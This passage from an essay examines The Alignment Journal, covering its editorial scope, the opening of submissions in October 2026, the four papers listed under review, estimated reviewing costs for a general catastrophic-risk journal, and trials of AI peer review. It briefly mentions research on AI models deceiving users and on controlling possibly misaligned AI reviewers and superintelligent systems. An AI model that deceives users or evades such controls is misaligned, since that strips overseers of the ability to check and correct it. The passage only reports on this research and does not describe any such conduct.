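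The editors decline some work without review, including benchmark papers, surveys without deep synthesis, and evaluations of a model's abilities or tendencies that make no theoretical or conceptual advance. The rule on evaluations is in tension with their stated interest in "rigorous empirical studies of misalignment in frontier AI systems". A careful measurement of how often a new model deceives its users could be declined under the rule or accepted for review as such a study, and authors will not know which until the editors make their first decisions.

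The value criterion is the part that a host discipline's journal cannot easily copy, because its referees often don't know the alignment literature.

The Alignment Journal changes little for catastrophic-risk research as a whole. Its editors are currently unlikely to review work on the governance, ethics or social impact of AI, and its subject excludes pandemics, nuclear war, volcanoes and climate change. Even within AI, most of the field's literature would not qualify because so much of it consists of overviews and policy arguments. The old model of rival teams that cut corners on safety is a borderline case, because the editors welcome game theory but the model's conclusions concern governance.

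The narrow scope is probably wise. Mathematicians will trust a journal of theorems more than one that also prints policy essays, and editors can review well only in areas they know. A general journal on catastrophic risk could not limit itself in this way, because its purpose would be to cover many fields.

### Submissions since October 2026

In September the managing editors began inviting selected authors to submit and promised to open submissions to everyone in October. On 22 October, MacKinlay, Murfet and colleagues (2026) announced in *The Alignment Journal* that anyone could submit.

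The Alignment Journal's home page that day listed four papers under review and none published. One identifies when a panel of AI reviewers, any of which may be misaligned, can safely approve another AI's actions. Another models how optimising hard for an imperfect copy of human values can lead to catastrophe. A third proves that sufficiently capable agents must contain a model of their surroundings, even if they act partly at random. The fourth reviews the limitations of more than twenty methods for controlling superintelligent AI.

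The four papers needed nine reviewers in total and had three, with two papers having none. That could be an early sign that money does not attract reviewers quickly, but the count dates from the day submissions opened to the public, and some papers may have been listed for only a few days. No published paper seems to have appeared by early December, but that means little after six weeks, since Jehn and colleagues waited five weeks for their first referee's report alone.

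The review of control methods is an example of a paper for which arXiv's rule and a journal's rules can conflict. The Alignment Journal requires submissions to be available as preprints on one of five repositories, including arXiv. A review article about AI belongs in arXiv's computer science section, which requires proof of peer review first. Without an exception, an author could not post the preprint until the article had been peer reviewed, and the journal would not review it without the preprint. The editors therefore waive the requirement for types of paper that the appropriate repository does not permit.

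### What a journal for the whole field would cost

Based on the Alignment Journal's figures, a new general journal that attracted 10% to 20% of the field's 150 or so documents a year would publish roughly 15 to 30 papers annually, or about one every two to three weeks.

| Reviewing cost per year | 15 papers | 30 papers |
|---|---|---|
| At the ODYSSEY rate of $850 a paper | $12,750 | $25,500 |
| At the Alignment Journal's planned $3,000 | $45,000 | $90,000 |
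| At $3,000, if editors reject half of what they send out | $90,000 | $180,000 |

The last row is the more realistic estimate for the higher rate, because reviewers also expect payment for papers that are rejected. None of the rows includes staff costs. The Alignment Journal has two managing editors, a software lead and a head of operations, whose time would probably cost more than all the reviewing. A general journal could avoid most of the staff costs by using an existing platform such as the Peer Community Journal, and most journals do not pay their reviewers.

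Even $180,000 is less than a quarter of what ALLFED asked for in its 2025 appeal. A funder who cared could afford it.

Finding 15 papers a year looks harder than finding the money. Excluding *The Monist*, the field's special issues since 2018 have produced about five articles a year, a third of the low estimate. Some of the 150 documents mention catastrophic risk only in passing, and their authors would not consider submitting to a catastrophe journal. If that is true of a third of them, the journal would need 15 of the remaining 100, all from authors willing to submit to an unknown title. In its first years it might well get five or ten.

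Reviewers would be scarce too. If each submission received an average of 2.5 reviews and half were rejected, publishing 15 to 30 papers a year would require 75 to 150 reviews. Many of the leading authors in the reviewer pool have already worked together.

AI could take over some of the reviewing. In an overview of current practice, the Alignment Journal's managing editors describe a trial at AAAI-26, a large AI conference, where organisers gave each of 22,977 submissions one clearly labelled AI review, at a cost of less than a dollar a paper. Survey respondents rated the AI reviews above the human ones on six of nine measures of quality. The largest gaps were in spotting technical errors and raising points nobody else had considered. The AI reviews were weaker at judging novelty and significance, and only 13.8% of reviewers said an AI review had changed their assessment.

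The Unjournal made a smaller comparison of model and human ratings, using between 33 and 45 papers. The strongest models' overall ratings agreed with human ratings about as well as human ratings agreed with one another. The Alignment Journal's managing editors call the comparison very preliminary, and newer models have since replaced those tested.

If this holds up, a general journal could get a good technical check of a soot or epidemic model for a few dollars, from an AI reviewer with some knowledge of every discipline involved. Paid human reviewers could then focus on whether the result matters for the survival of civilisation, the kind of question on which the AAAI reviews were weakest.
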